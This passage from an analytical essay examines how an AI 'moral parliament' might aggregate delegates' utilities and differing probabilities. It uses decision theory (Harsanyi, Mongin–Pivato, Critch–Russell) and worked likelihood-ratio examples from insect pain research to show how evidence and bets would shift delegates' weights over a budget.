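Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, as they might for a roulette wheel. Mongin and Pivato consider subjective probabilities, which may differ from person to person, as in a horse race. Suppose two people and the group they form all maximize expected utility, the group respects unanimity, and the two people agree about at least one pair of options. If their utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical. Mongin and Pivato call this an impossibility theorem because it rules out a common and reasonable kind of disagreement.

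Ann and Bob can illustrate the proof. If a group gives them equal weights and respects their beliefs, it scores a plan by multiplying each person's utility in each situation by the probability that person assigns to the situation and by a weight of 0.5, then adding the results.

| | Ann's utility counts for | Bob's utility counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Deal goes through | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
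| Deal fails | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

Ann's utility counts four times as much as Bob's if the deal goes through, and a quarter as much if it fails. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can't score plans this way, because it must value the same outcome equally in both situations, even if it considers one more likely. The group could meet this requirement if Ann and Bob had the same probabilities or the same utilities, or if it ignored one of them.

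A successor with moving weights drops the requirement. It wants Alice to have the cake if the cake is red and Bob to have it if it is green, although the cake is just as good to eat either way. Mongin and Pivato think this gives up too much, because a person's choices then no longer reveal a unique set of probabilities. An observer who saw Ann's utility count for 0.4 couldn't tell whether the successor had multiplied a weight of 0.5 by a probability of 0.8, or a weight of 0.8 by a probability of 0.5. This matters less to designers who chose both numbers than to an outsider trying to work out what the AI believes.

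### What later work offers instead

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) keep a single maximizer by requiring the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the choice depends on events to which every member gives the same probability. A group that follows this rule maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, using a weighted average of their probabilities. It can reject Ann and Bob's reform because they disagree about the trade deal.

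Averaging probabilities goes wrong when people have different information. In a counterexample from Mongin and Pivato, two people give probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 percent to three possibilities. One then learns that the third is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Each is now 96 percent sure of a different possibility, and both give the second only 4 percent, so the average for the second is also 4 percent. But if they shared what they had learned, they would know that the second must be true. A plan that pays 100 unless the second is true therefore seems worth 96 to each of them, though it will pay nothing. Because they agree on the probability that it will pay, the group should choose it under the rule of Gilboa and colleagues.

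A parliament inside one AI can avoid this by giving every delegate all the data. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante argue more broadly that what a group should believe is a question about evidence, while how it should combine its members' utilities is a question of ethics, so there is no reason for one theorem to answer both.

They therefore treat the two questions separately. For utilities, they require the group to respect unanimity only about bets on events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, nearly everyone would give a one in ten chance that the hundredth decimal digit of some unknown quantity is a 7. This requirement is enough to show that the group must maximize a weighted sum of utilities, and it leaves the group's beliefs about everything else open.

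A designer could likewise let the delegates bargain over weights while taking the probabilities from the best forecasts. A participant in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* similarly argued that, because the AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone else, it should respect what people would unanimously want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. Another wasn't sure, and thought it probably depended on what priors really are and whether people have the same ones. The first participant's argument seems stronger for a moral parliament than for a society, because the AI has all the evidence the delegates have.

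Shared beliefs may not be enough if they are vague. In Kurata and Nakamura's original version of the example, Ann and Bob both think the probability of the situation that favours Ann could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, and they judge one option at least as good as another only if that holds at every probability in the range. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform looks better to Ann at 80 percent and to Bob at 20 percent.

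The reform lowers their combined utility by 40 in both situations, so the group has a reason not to respect this shared reluctance, even though respecting it may seem natural. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects such reluctance can usually take only one person's tastes into account, even if everyone has the same range of probabilities. An AI that gave insect sentience a probability of "somewhere between 20 and 80 percent" would have the same problem if its delegates used the whole range and it treated their shared reluctance as agreement. Giving every delegate the same single number would avoid the problem.

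### Whether disagreement could last inside one AI

The theorem about moving weights assumes the parties still disagree once they know each other's beliefs. Critch considers this unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has observed things she hasn't, since she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information. Delegates inside one AI would have no such information to trade if they all had the same data.

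Delegates with the same data can still disagree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge, but people with different priors can. A designer could create different priors by building each delegate from a separate model, trained on the writings of people who support that delegate's theory. These delegates could study the same experiments, hear each other's conclusions and still disagree, so the earlier theorem would apply to them. But the AI would then be settling bets at odds it didn't itself believe, and it could end up adopting plans like Ann and Bob's reform.

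The designer could instead give each delegate the credences the AI itself would have if it assumed that the delegate's theory was correct. These delegates would also continue to disagree, because each must keep assuming its own theory is correct whatever the others believe. The theorem would apply mathematically, since it requires only that each delegate assign a definite probability to every observation.

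Disagreement of this kind is easier to justify, because the delegates' probabilities, weighted by the AI's credences in their theories, average out to the AI's own. In the inquiry example, the animal delegate gives a 70 percent chance to a result that favours animals, and the human delegate gives it 20 percent. With credences of 40 percent in the animal delegate's theory and 60 percent in the human delegate's, the average is 40 percent, which matches the AI's own estimate. If the starting weights also equal the credences, the effective weights after the inquiry are proportional to the AI's new credences in the two theories, so shifting the weights is the same as learning. If the starting weights come from a bargain, such as 3 to 1 when the credences are 9 to 1, their ratio would change by the same factor but wouldn't match the AI's credences before or after the inquiry.

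Delegates with beliefs of this kind would disagree about an experiment on bees only if the AI itself thought the result was evidence for one theory over another.

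## Turning research on insect sentience into evidence the successor can score

Suppose the designer does make the animal delegate 60 percent sure that insects are sentient, meaning that they have feelings that are good or bad for them, such as pleasure and pain, and the human delegate only 10 percent sure. This disagreement can't change the delegates' weights by itself, because nobody observes sentience. Researchers observe what insects do, so the delegates have to turn their views into forecasts of behaviour, for example whether a cricket with one burned antenna will clean it for longer than the other.

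Some forecasts would be useless because both delegates would make them. Insects clearly have nociception, the ability to detect and respond to harmful stimuli. In people, this can happen without pain. The philosopher Bob Fischer points out in Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness* that people pull their hand back from a hot stove before they feel anything. Both delegates would be nearly certain that a fly will jump off a hot plate, so neither would gain weight when it did.

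*Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews a more useful kind of test, on crustaceans that hide in dark shelters. When researchers electrically shocked them inside a shelter, the animals left it and avoided it afterwards. A reflex alone can't explain a change in priorities that lasts long after the shock, so people who disagree about pain in crustaceans might well have expected different results.

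### Tending a burned antenna

An old argument against insect pain is that insects carry on despite severe injuries. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* describes how the entomologist C. H. Eisemann made this case in an influential 1984 review. People still cite ants that walk on broken legs and male mantises that continue to mate while their partners eat them. Fischer replies that male mantises often fight fiercely to avoid being eaten. According to *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), many people had also claimed that insects don't protect injured body parts, but nobody had tested this claim.

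In that study, researchers touched bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65 °C. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one. They also groomed it more than bees did after an unheated probe or no touch.

*Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (2026) reports a similar result in a species that farms raise in huge numbers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, researchers bought 80 crickets from a pet supplier and held each one still with a sponge. Each cricket received three treatments in random order: a touch on one antenna with a soldering iron at 65 °C, a touch on the same antenna with an unheated iron, and handling without the iron. The researchers filmed the cricket for ten minutes after each treatment, and observers who didn't know which treatment it had received scored the film.

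The crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna after the hot iron as after the cold one. They also groomed it about four times as long as when the iron hadn't touched them. Neither their sex nor a more stressful environment made a difference.

The results were less consistent in another species. Taylor (2025), in *Assessing antennal grooming as a flexible self-protective behaviour in two-spotted crickets*, used a 70 °C probe and found that both sexes groomed the heated antenna in longer bouts, but only females clearly groomed it in more bouts. A forecast that "crickets will groom more" would have been right about the length of bouts but wrong about their number in males.

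Grooming can also increase without injury. In *TRP channel activation and cholinergic signaling in insect thermoregulation* (2026), a drug that blocks certain nerve receptors made cockroaches groom their antennae for an average of 107 seconds, about three times as long as untreated ones. Each group had only eight cockroaches. A general increase in grooming wouldn't explain why crickets favour the heated side.

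### How much the grooming counts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. Here it is the probability of the result if insects are sentient, divided by its probability if they aren't. A ratio above 1 favours sentience, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. None of these studies gives the two probabilities, so delegates would have to estimate them. The figures below are only illustrations.

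If the bumblebees are sentient, we might give them an 80 percent chance of tending a burned antenna. The chance isn't higher because a bee in pain might keep still, or the burn might be too mild to hurt. If they aren't sentient, we might still give them a 40 percent chance, since unconscious animals can protect themselves. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that rats without a functioning forebrain still protect injured parts of their bodies, and that most people think such animals are not conscious. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2.

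The weights move by less than this. Each delegate's forecast mixes the two possibilities according to how probable they think sentience is:

- Animal delegate: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%
- Human delegate: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

When the bees tend the antenna, the animal delegate's weight relative to the human delegate's grows by a factor of 64/44, or about 1.45. Both delegates also revise their confidence that insects are sentient, to 75 percent for the animal delegate and 18 percent for the human delegate.

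These figures assume that the delegates agree about what unfeeling bees would do. A human delegate who believed the old claim that insects ignore their injuries might have given unfeeling bees only a 5 percent chance of tending a burn. Their forecast would then have been 12.5 percent. They would have lost about four fifths of their weight relative to the animal delegate and ended up 64 percent sure that bees are sentient.

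The cricket study should count for less than the bumblebee study, even though its design was at least as good. Once we know that bees tend their burns, crickets are likely to do the same whether or not insects feel anything. Raising the probability of the cricket result to 84 percent if insects feel and 70 percent if they don't gives a ratio of 1.2. Together the two studies then have a ratio of 2.4, whereas treating them as unrelated would give 4. A delegate who made that mistake would become too confident and forecast the next study badly.

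### Injured bees that did not seek morphine

We might expect animals that feel pain to seek relief from it. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) describes an experiment in which injured honeybees could choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution containing morphine. The injured bees showed no stronger preference for the morphine than uninjured bees did.

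The bees' lack of preference for morphine counts only slightly against sentience, because morphine might not relieve a bee's pain, or a bee might not connect the drink with the relief. Fischer and colleagues warn that negative results sometimes come from experiments that don't suit the animal. Suppose the probability of finding no preference is 70 percent if bees are sentient and 95 percent if they aren't. The ratio is 0.74. If the bees had sought out the morphine, the probabilities would have been 30 and 5 percent, for a ratio of 6. So before the experiment, the delegates could have expected a small shift in weight, with a small chance of a large one.

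| Finding | Probability if insects are sentient | Probability if they aren't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebees tend a burned antenna | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Crickets do too, given that bees do | 84% | 70% | 1.2 |
| Injured honeybees don't prefer morphine | 70% | 95% | 0.74 |

If the morphine result is independent of the other two, we can multiply the ratios to get about 1.8. That would raise the human delegate's credence in insect sentience from 10 to 16 percent and the animal delegate's from 60 to 73 percent, so they would still disagree a great deal.

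The honeybee study also named more informative tests. It noted that nobody had yet reported prolonged grooming directed at an injury, and suggested studying how bees trade off harm against other needs. Bumblebees have since passed both kinds of test. A successor needs predictions about tests like these, made before anyone knows the results. A delegate whose probabilities came from reading the 2024 study couldn't fairly earn weight for forecasting its results.

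### Trade-offs, tastes and lasting sensitivity

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), bees could drink from feeders that were unheated or painfully hot by human standards. They avoided the hot feeders less when those held the sweeter sugar solution. The bees chose from memory, so their brains must have weighed the heat against the sugar before the bees felt the heat or tasted the sugar. The study calls this consistent with a capacity for pain but "not a formal proof".

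Researchers have also looked for signs of pleasure. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees seem to lick their lips after sweet treats* reports a July 2026 study of the tongue movements bees make after a sweet drink. Dopamine made the bees more eager for sugar but didn't increase these movements. A cannabis-like chemical made them less eager but strengthened their reactions when they did drink. The researchers think bees may distinguish wanting something from liking it. But two separate circuits could produce this pattern without any feeling, so the likelihood ratio for sentience may be only slightly above 1.

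A person with an old injury may find even gentle warmth painful. Fruit flies that have lost a leg react similarly, trying to escape at 38 °C instead of the usual 42 °C. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, looked for this sensitivity in black garden ants. They anaesthetized 300 ants, then cut off the end of one leg in 100, burned the same part in another 100, and only handled the rest. They put the ants on a hot plate after 20 minutes, 24 hours and 96 hours, and raised the temperature in steps to 42 °C.

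| Temperature at which ants reacted after 96 hours | Uninjured | Amputated | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by walking speed | 38 °C | 36 °C | 40 °C |
| Measured by time spent moving | 40 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |

The amputated ants were more sensitive than uninjured ones on both measures, while the burned ants were more sensitive on one and less sensitive on the other. Vorjans and colleagues suspect that the burns did more damage than intended and made it hard for the ants to walk. Only 70 of the burned ants survived for 96 hours, compared with 87 of the uninjured ants and 85 of the amputated ones. The researchers call their results far from conclusive, though they think lasting pain-like responses in insects are now more likely.

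In the burned-ant experiment, the choice of measure can decide which delegate gains weight. Suppose the animal delegate gave an 80 percent chance to burned ants reacting at a lower temperature than uninjured ones, and the human delegate gave it 50 percent. If the successor scores time spent moving, the animal delegate's relative weight grows by a factor of 1.6. If it scores walking speed, that weight falls by 60 percent, because the animal delegate gave only a 20 percent chance to what happened. Neither change would be much evidence about pain if the soldering iron had simply crippled the ants. The delegates could in theory avoid the problem by giving a probability to every combination of results, including the burns going wrong, but in practice a designer would probably have to choose a few measures in advance.

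### Why a checklist isn't a likelihood ratio

Reviews of the evidence often use a checklist that the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed in 2021. Four of its eight criteria concern the nervous system. The animal should have nociceptors, which are nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli, and brain regions that combine information from several senses. Nerve pathways should connect the two, and drugs such as painkillers should change how the animal responds to harm. The other four criteria concern behaviour. The animal should trade off harm against reward, protect an injury, learn to avoid harm, and seek painkillers when injured.

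For the purposes of welfare law, the evidence that an animal is sentient counts as strong if the animal meets at least five criteria with high confidence. Cockroaches, termites, adult flies and adult mosquitoes meet six. With the new study, crickets meet five, according to ScienceAlert. Fischer and colleagues calculate that birds would have met only three on the evidence available in 1969, just before the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds. They think this shows that five is a demanding enough standard for precaution, but stress that meeting it doesn't mean an animal is probably sentient.

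A successor can't simply turn six ticks into a probability. Some criteria may be better evidence than others, and some overlap. An animal can hardly have pathways from nociceptors to the brain without having nociceptors, so counting both as independent evidence would exaggerate the case. Fischer and colleagues suggest giving some criteria more points and awarding only part of the points for weak evidence. They also note that the checklist gives zero both when nobody has looked for a trait and when researchers have looked and failed to find it. Scoring those two cases differently would affect only the honeybee result so far.

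The number of ticks also depends on what researchers study. An animal can gain a tick when someone runs a new experiment, so a delegate who forecasts that crickets will soon meet six criteria is partly forecasting research funding. The evidence for an order often comes from a few species. Most research on bees, wasps and ants concerns fairly large social species, but most species in that order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. A study of bumblebees might double the odds that bumblebees are sentient while hardly changing the odds for those wasps.

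Checklists suit lawmakers, who need a threshold for action. Even so, Veit (2026, *Breaking News*) and 125 others complain in an open letter that Britain has no established process for deciding when new evidence should prompt a review of an animal's legal status. A successor with moving weights needs no threshold, since every result could shift the weights slightly. But it needs probabilities for results that a checklist would ignore, such as a weak preference or a failed replication.

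### Robots that act as if they hurt

The biologist Shelley Adamo has made perhaps the strongest case against treating insect behaviour as evidence. As the online discussion *Why doesn't the robot argument also similarly count against conscious suffering* summarizes it, engineers can build robots that behave as if they were in pain, learn from bad experiences and avoid harm without feeling anything. Insects have small brains that evolved to produce complex behaviour as simply as possible. If that behaviour doesn't require feeling, insects probably evolved without it.

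If this is right, unfeeling insects would do nearly everything sentient ones do. The probability that an unfeeling bee tends its burns might be 75 percent instead of 40, which would make the ratio 80/75, or about 1.07. Ten independent results of that strength would together be slightly weaker evidence than one result with a ratio of 2.

An obvious reply, which is in the discussion's title, is that the argument seems to apply to birds and other mammals too. Fischer gives a related reply in Asterisk, that scientists may one day explain every human response to injury in terms of nerve cells, and that won't show that people don't suffer.

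In LSE's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2024), Birch calls himself a reasonable sceptic and argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue. Delegates could argue this way indefinitely without changing their weights, because Fischer's reply defends the possibility of insect pain without making it any easier to test. Once delegates understand how a behaviour works, they will make the same forecast whether or not they think the animal feels anything. In fruit flies, losing a leg kills nerve cells that normally restrain the escape circuit, so the fly becomes more sensitive to heat. Two delegates who knew this might both have put the chance of finding the same thing in ants at 65 percent. Their relative weights wouldn't have changed when Vorjans and colleagues found it, even if one delegate was sure that ants feel pain and the other was sure they don't.

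Insect research can shift weight between delegates mainly while they disagree about mechanisms. As neuroscience improves, their forecasts will converge, and they may still disagree about sentience in a way that can't be scored by experiment.

### How the ratio depends on a theory of consciousness

Some theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the animal is aware of being in it. A bee could tend its antenna without that awareness, so on these theories grooming has a ratio close to 1. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker instead proposes that experience is an integrated simulation of the body in its surroundings, which the midbrain produces in people. To groom the correct antenna, a bee may need to represent where on its body it was harmed. A delegate who accepted Merker's theory might give grooming an 80 percent chance if bees are sentient and 20 percent if they aren't, for a ratio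 of 4.

Birch prefers to assume less, suggesting only that consciousness helps with a cluster of abilities. One is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap in time. People seem to manage this only when they are aware of the link. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (2023) reports that fruit flies can do it too. On Birch's approach, that might be better evidence of sentience than grooming, but Adamo could reply that a simple robot can also remember a light for one second.

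According to integrated information theory, nearly everything is conscious to some degree. A delegate who accepted it would already be almost certain that bees have experiences, so the grooming study couldn't change their mind much. Another delegate might think that only humans are conscious and still make the same forecasts. Research would then never move weight between the two delegates.

*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* describes a model that combines thirteen views about what counts as evidence of consciousness, weighting each by how probable experts think it is. The model gives a likelihood ratio of 28.33 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for the language models of 2024. The ratio for chickens would raise a 10 percent credence in chicken consciousness to 34 percent, and a 50 percent credence to 82 percent. Delegates could use a similar model for insects,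 but they would disagree about both the starting credence and the weights for the views.

### How much insects feel and how many there are

A delegate who cares about insects needs to know how many are affected and how intensely they can suffer, as well as whether they feel. People kill or sell alive about 400 billion farmed crickets each year, according to Smithsonian magazine's report on the cricket study. Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year* gives a slightly lower figure. The difference between the two estimates matters far less than our ignorance of how intensely a cricket can suffer.

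Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that crickets are sentient, and that if they are, each one's suffering counts for a thousandth of a person's. The 400 billion crickets then count for 40 million people. With the bumblebee study's likelihood ratio of 2, the chance of sentience rises to 18 percent and the total to about 73 million. But if each cricket's suffering counted for a tenth of a person's instead of a thousandth, the original 40 million would become 4 billion.

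No current experiment can settle that choice. The feeders that bumblebees visit show how much extra sugar makes up for heat, but this compares heat and sweetness only within a single bee. A bee that felt both ten times as strongly would visit the same feeders.

More dramatic behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Fischer describes an experiment in which Korean researchers gave fruit flies the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes peppers hot. The flies then refused food laced with capsaicin until they starved to death. They may have been in agony, but an unfeeling fly with a fixed rule against eating capsaicin would have starved too. Fischer and other colleagues have tried to compare the intensity of pain across species, and concluded that insects aren't that different from many other animals. A delegate could reject this judgment about brains and behaviour without ever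 making a bad forecast.

### Accurate forecasts from a delegate with the wrong values

Suppose the human delegate's beliefs come partly from research on pest control, which is full of facts about how insects respond to harm. This delegate gives an 80 percent chance that crickets will tend a burned antenna. The animal delegate, whose beliefs come mainly from books on ethics, gives only 64 percent. When the crickets tend their burns, the animal delegate's weight falls by a fifth relative to the human delegate's. The delegate who cares about crickets therefore has less power to protect them after the evidence that they can suffer has become slightly stronger.

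A good forecast is no evidence for the delegate's moral theory. If the delegate gains weight for forecasting well, that weight applies to everything the successor decides. The animal delegate could gain weight from a good forecast about bees, and might then use it to take money from hospitals.

A designer might try to limit the damage by keeping separate weights for separate subjects, so that forecasts about insects affected only decisions about insects. But this would usually produce decisions that both delegates could improve on by their own standards. If the human delegate's weight were three times the animal delegate's for the hospital budget and equal to it for pesticides, both could gain from a trade in which the human delegate gave up some hospital money in return for a little more spraying.

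## What the successor does when insects prove sentient

If researchers proved that insects are sentient, a parliament's successor might give insects a fifth, half or all of its budget, depending on what the delegates had believed and agreed to before the proof. Two cases with invented numbers illustrate this. In the first, the two delegates agree on how likely insect sentience is, but bet on it because the answer matters more to one of them. In the second, they bet because they disagree about how likely it is.

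### A bet on the size of the universe

The first case copies a trade between a utilitarian and an egoist from Wei Dai's 2014 essay. Tom, the utilitarian, cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve, the egoist, would rather have good things soon. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations before it runs down, and a 50 percent chance that it can support a number too large to write out. For Tom, more computation means room for more happy minds.

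Tom owns $1 million. He promises to give Eve all of it if the universe turns out to be small, and she promises to give him $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Tom is happy with these terms because a little extra money in the large universe might slightly improve the prospects of a vast number of minds, which matters more to him than anything he could buy in the small one. Eve enjoys money equally in either universe, so she expects to come out $450,000 ahead.

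Dai argued that in a moral parliament, the delegates who care most about the far future would trade their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. But cosmologists' best guess is now that the universe is small, so delegates who care little about the far future would control anyone whose delegates had made this trade earlier. Dai still cared about the far future and wondered whether that was a mistake.

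### The same bet on insects

Suppose human-centred theories have 80 percent of a parliament's seats, and theories that count animals have the other 20 percent. Each side has one delegate. Both delegates think there is a 10 percent chance that insects are sentient, and both expect to find out before they spend the budget.

The human delegate values the whole budget at 1 whether or not insects are sentient. The animal delegate values it at 1 if insects feel nothing, because the money can then only help other animals, and at 100 if they are sentient, because it can help so many of them. Returns don't diminish, so half the budget is worth half as much.

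| Arrangement | People's share if insects feel nothing | People's share if insects are sentient | Human delegate expects | Animal delegate expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side spends its own share | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 2.18 |
| The delegates bet | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 10 |

The animal delegate's 2.18 is a fifth of the whole budget's average value, 10.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100). An 80–20 lottery for control of the whole budget would give both delegates the same expected values as the split.

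Both delegates do better by betting. The human delegate gives up 80 percent of the budget if insects are sentient, which has a 10 percent chance, for an expected loss of 8 percent of the budget. In return, the delegate gains another 20 percent if they are not, which has a 90 percent chance, for an expected gain of 18 percent. The human delegate would accept these terms whenever the probability of sentience was below 20 percent.

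The animal delegate gains from the bet if the budget is worth over 2.25 times more to them when insects are sentient than when they are not, so the stakes don't have to be 100 to 1. If it is worth three times as much, they would expect 0.30 with the bet and 0.24 without it.

A successor with fixed weights of 10 for the human delegate and 1 for the animal delegate would carry out the bet. If insects feel nothing, spending the budget on people scores 10 and spending it on animals scores 1. If insects are sentient, spending it on people still scores 10 but spending it on insects scores 100, so the successor spends the whole budget on insects. Because the delegates share their beliefs, the discovery leaves the weights unchanged and affects only how much good the animal delegate thinks the money can do.

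The delegates would settle on exactly this bet only under some bargaining rules. The Nash solution selects it when the exponents are equal. If the credences are the exponents instead, people would keep about 43 percent of the budget even if insects were sentient. The successor couldn't reproduce that split by maximizing, because the only weights that allow it are 100 to 1, and with those weights every division of the money would score the same once insects proved sentient.

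### How much evidence it would take

If the answer were certain, a successor with any ratio of weights between 1 to 1 and 100 to 1 would carry out the bet. Real evidence is likely to leave some doubt, and the ratio determines how much doubt the successor will tolerate. If the probability of sentience is q, the budget is worth 1 + 99q to the animal delegate. The successor gives the budget to insects when that value exceeds the human delegate's weight.

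| Human weight to animal weight | Insects get the budget when the probability of sentience exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 15 to 1 | 14% |
| 50 to 1 | 49% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% |

Weights of 10 to 1 therefore work only if the successor can wait to spend the budget until it learns whether insects are sentient. The delegates start out 10 percent sure that they are, which is already above the threshold. If the successor had to spend the budget on its first day, it would give all of it to insects. The human delegate would get nothing, despite having agreed to the bet because it seemed to offer a 90 percent chance of the whole budget.

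At 15 to 1, people would get the first budget, but after a single finding the whole of the next one could go to insects. A likelihood ratio of 2, the figure used earlier for bumblebees that tend a burned antenna, would be enough, because it would raise the probability of sentience from 10 to 18 percent. A human delegate who understood this would argue for a ratio much closer to 99 to 1. The animal delegate would resist, because insects might then never get a budget, since behavioural research can't provide the proof they would need.

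### Swamping by unanimous consent

A moral parliament is supposed to prevent swamping, but its delegates have voted for a successor that allows it. The successor spends the whole budget on insects because there are so many of them, even though theories that count animals held only a fifth of the seats. The discovery that insects are sentient doesn't make those theories more probable. Someone who was 80 percent confident that only people matter would still be 80 percent confident, yet the successor would spend nothing on people.

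Kaczmarek and colleagues expect bargaining to resist fanaticism, because each theory gives up its proportional share of the resources only for something it ranks higher. They infer that bargaining is unlikely to favour an option that has great value according to one improbable theory and none according to all the others.

Spending everything on insects is such an option once we know whether insects are sentient. It passes because the delegates agreed to it earlier as half of a bet, and the human delegate wanted the other half.

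The Nash solution's indifference to scale doesn't prevent the animal delegate from concentrating all their influence on the situation where insects are sentient. However their utilities are scaled, the budget is worth a hundred times as much to them in that situation as in the one where insects feel nothing, and that ratio makes them willing to give up so much in the latter.

Delegates could still make the insect bet if they were barred from bargaining further ahead than the AI can plan. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options at any moment are the plans it can decide on at that moment. No ordinary person can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily decide at once whether to let two people die and where to donate $1 million. Almost anyone could also adopt the plan "Spend it on people unless insects turn out to be sentient", and an AI that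 can plan further ahead than a person could make many more bets of this kind.

More bets might help the human delegate. If the parliament faced dozens of independent questions like this one, about crabs, snails, worms and so on, the delegate could expect to win about nine in ten and would rarely end up with nothing. That risk is greatest when a single question decides most of what the successor will ever spend.

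### Delegates who disagree about sentience

In the second case, the delegates start with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the human delegate thinks the chance that insects are sentient is only 20 percent, while the animal delegate thinks it is 80 percent. They know each other's views and still disagree. Insects matter to the animal delegate only if they are sentient, and this time there are no other animals to spend the money on.

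Returns now diminish because each delegate's utility is the logarithm of their side's share of the budget. Doubling a share adds the same utility whether it rises from 1 to 2 percent or from 40 to 80 percent. A successor that maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities divides the budget in proportion to their coefficients. The coefficient for people is the human delegate's effective weight, and the coefficient for insects is the animal delegate's effective weight times the probability that delegate now gives to insect sentience.

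Before any research, these numbers are 0.8 for people and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for insects, so insects get 16.7 percent of the budget. The successor then learns the result of an experiment. Both delegates agree that a positive result has an 80 percent chance if insects are sentient and a 20 percent chance if they aren't.

Suppose the result is positive. The human delegate had given this a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent, so their effective weight falls to 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256. The animal delegate had given it 68 percent, so theirs falls to 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136. The animal delegate is now 94 percent sure that insects are sentient, and 94 percent of 0.136 is 0.128. That is half of 0.256, so insects get a third of the budget.

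The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, the delegates keep their differing priors, but the successor holds their weights at 0.8 and 0.2. In the other, both delegates start with a 50 percent credence in sentience, so the successor has no reason to change their weights.

| What the successor has learned | Different priors, moving weights | Different priors, constant weights | Shared prior of 50% |
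|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| A negative result | 5.6% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| A positive result | 33.3% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Proof that insects are sentient | 50% | 20% | 20% |

With constant weights, a positive result hardly helps insects, because the animal delegate was already fairly sure that they are sentient. Its confidence rises from 80 to 94 percent, which raises the insects' share only from 16.7 to 19.0 percent. The rest of the increase to 33.3 percent happens because the human delegate loses a bet. If the result is negative, the human delegate wins that bet, and insects lose about half of what they would have received with constant weights.

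As with the hospital budget, both delegates would prefer weights that change with the evidence only if they first bargained again over the starting weights. If the successor will see one experiment and then spend the money, both expect more from weights that start at 5 to 1 and change with the result than from constant weights of 4 to 1. With the changing weights, the successor would give insects 28.6 percent of the money after a positive result and 4.5 percent after a negative one.

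### Why the weights stop moving

Differences in how well delegates forecast can compound without limit, but here there is a ceiling. After any series of findings,

ratio of animal weight to human weight = starting ratio × (animal delegate's probability of the findings ÷ human delegate's probability of the findings)

This is the weight rule that Critch and Russell proved, written as a ratio. The delegates agree about how probable the findings are if insects are sentient, which we can call S, and how probable they are if insects aren't, which we can call N. They disagree only about sentience itself, so their forecasts are different mixtures of the same two numbers:

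- Animal delegate: 0.8 × S + 0.2 × N
- Human delegate: 0.2 × S + 0.8 × N

As evidence for sentience accumulates, N becomes tiny compared with S and the second part of each forecast stops mattering. The forecasts approach 0.8 × S and 0.2 × S, and S cancels when we divide one by the other. So the weight ratio can never rise above

starting ratio × (animal delegate's prior for sentience ÷ human delegate's prior for sentience)

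Here the ratio of the animal delegate's weight to the human delegate's becomes 0.25 × 4 = 1. The animal delegate started with a quarter of the human delegate's weight but gave sentience four times the probability, so proof of sentience makes their weights equal and insects get half the budget. Proof that insects feel nothing would multiply the starting ratio by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, the delegates' priors for that possibility, leaving the animal delegate with one sixteenth of the human delegate's weight.

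The successor approaches the ceiling quickly. If independent experiments keep giving positive results, insects get 33.3 percent of the budget after one experiment, 44.4 percent after two and 48.5 percent after three. Most of the shift in weight happens while sentience is still uncertain, because once both delegates are nearly certain of it, they make the same forecasts and have nothing left to bet on.

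The human delegate's prior on insect sentience largely determines how much the ceiling protects them. If they had started only 1 percent sure that insects were sentient, insects would have received 95 percent of the budget after proof. If they had ruled it out completely, there would have been no ceiling and insects would have received the whole budget. A human delegate therefore benefits from taking the possibility of insect sentience seriously, even if they don't care about insects.

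The ceiling also depends on the delegates agreeing about how sentient insects and unfeeling insects would behave. A human delegate who thought that unfeeling insects always ignore their injuries would lose extra weight each time researchers found insects that didn't. After enough such studies, the animal delegate's relative weight could rise far above 1 to 1.

If the delegates share a prior, the weight ratio stays at 0.25, so insects get at most 20 percent, and only with proof of sentience. If their priors differ, the human delegate loses more, in exchange for the larger share it would have kept if the research had found nothing.

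### When a percentage point decides the budget

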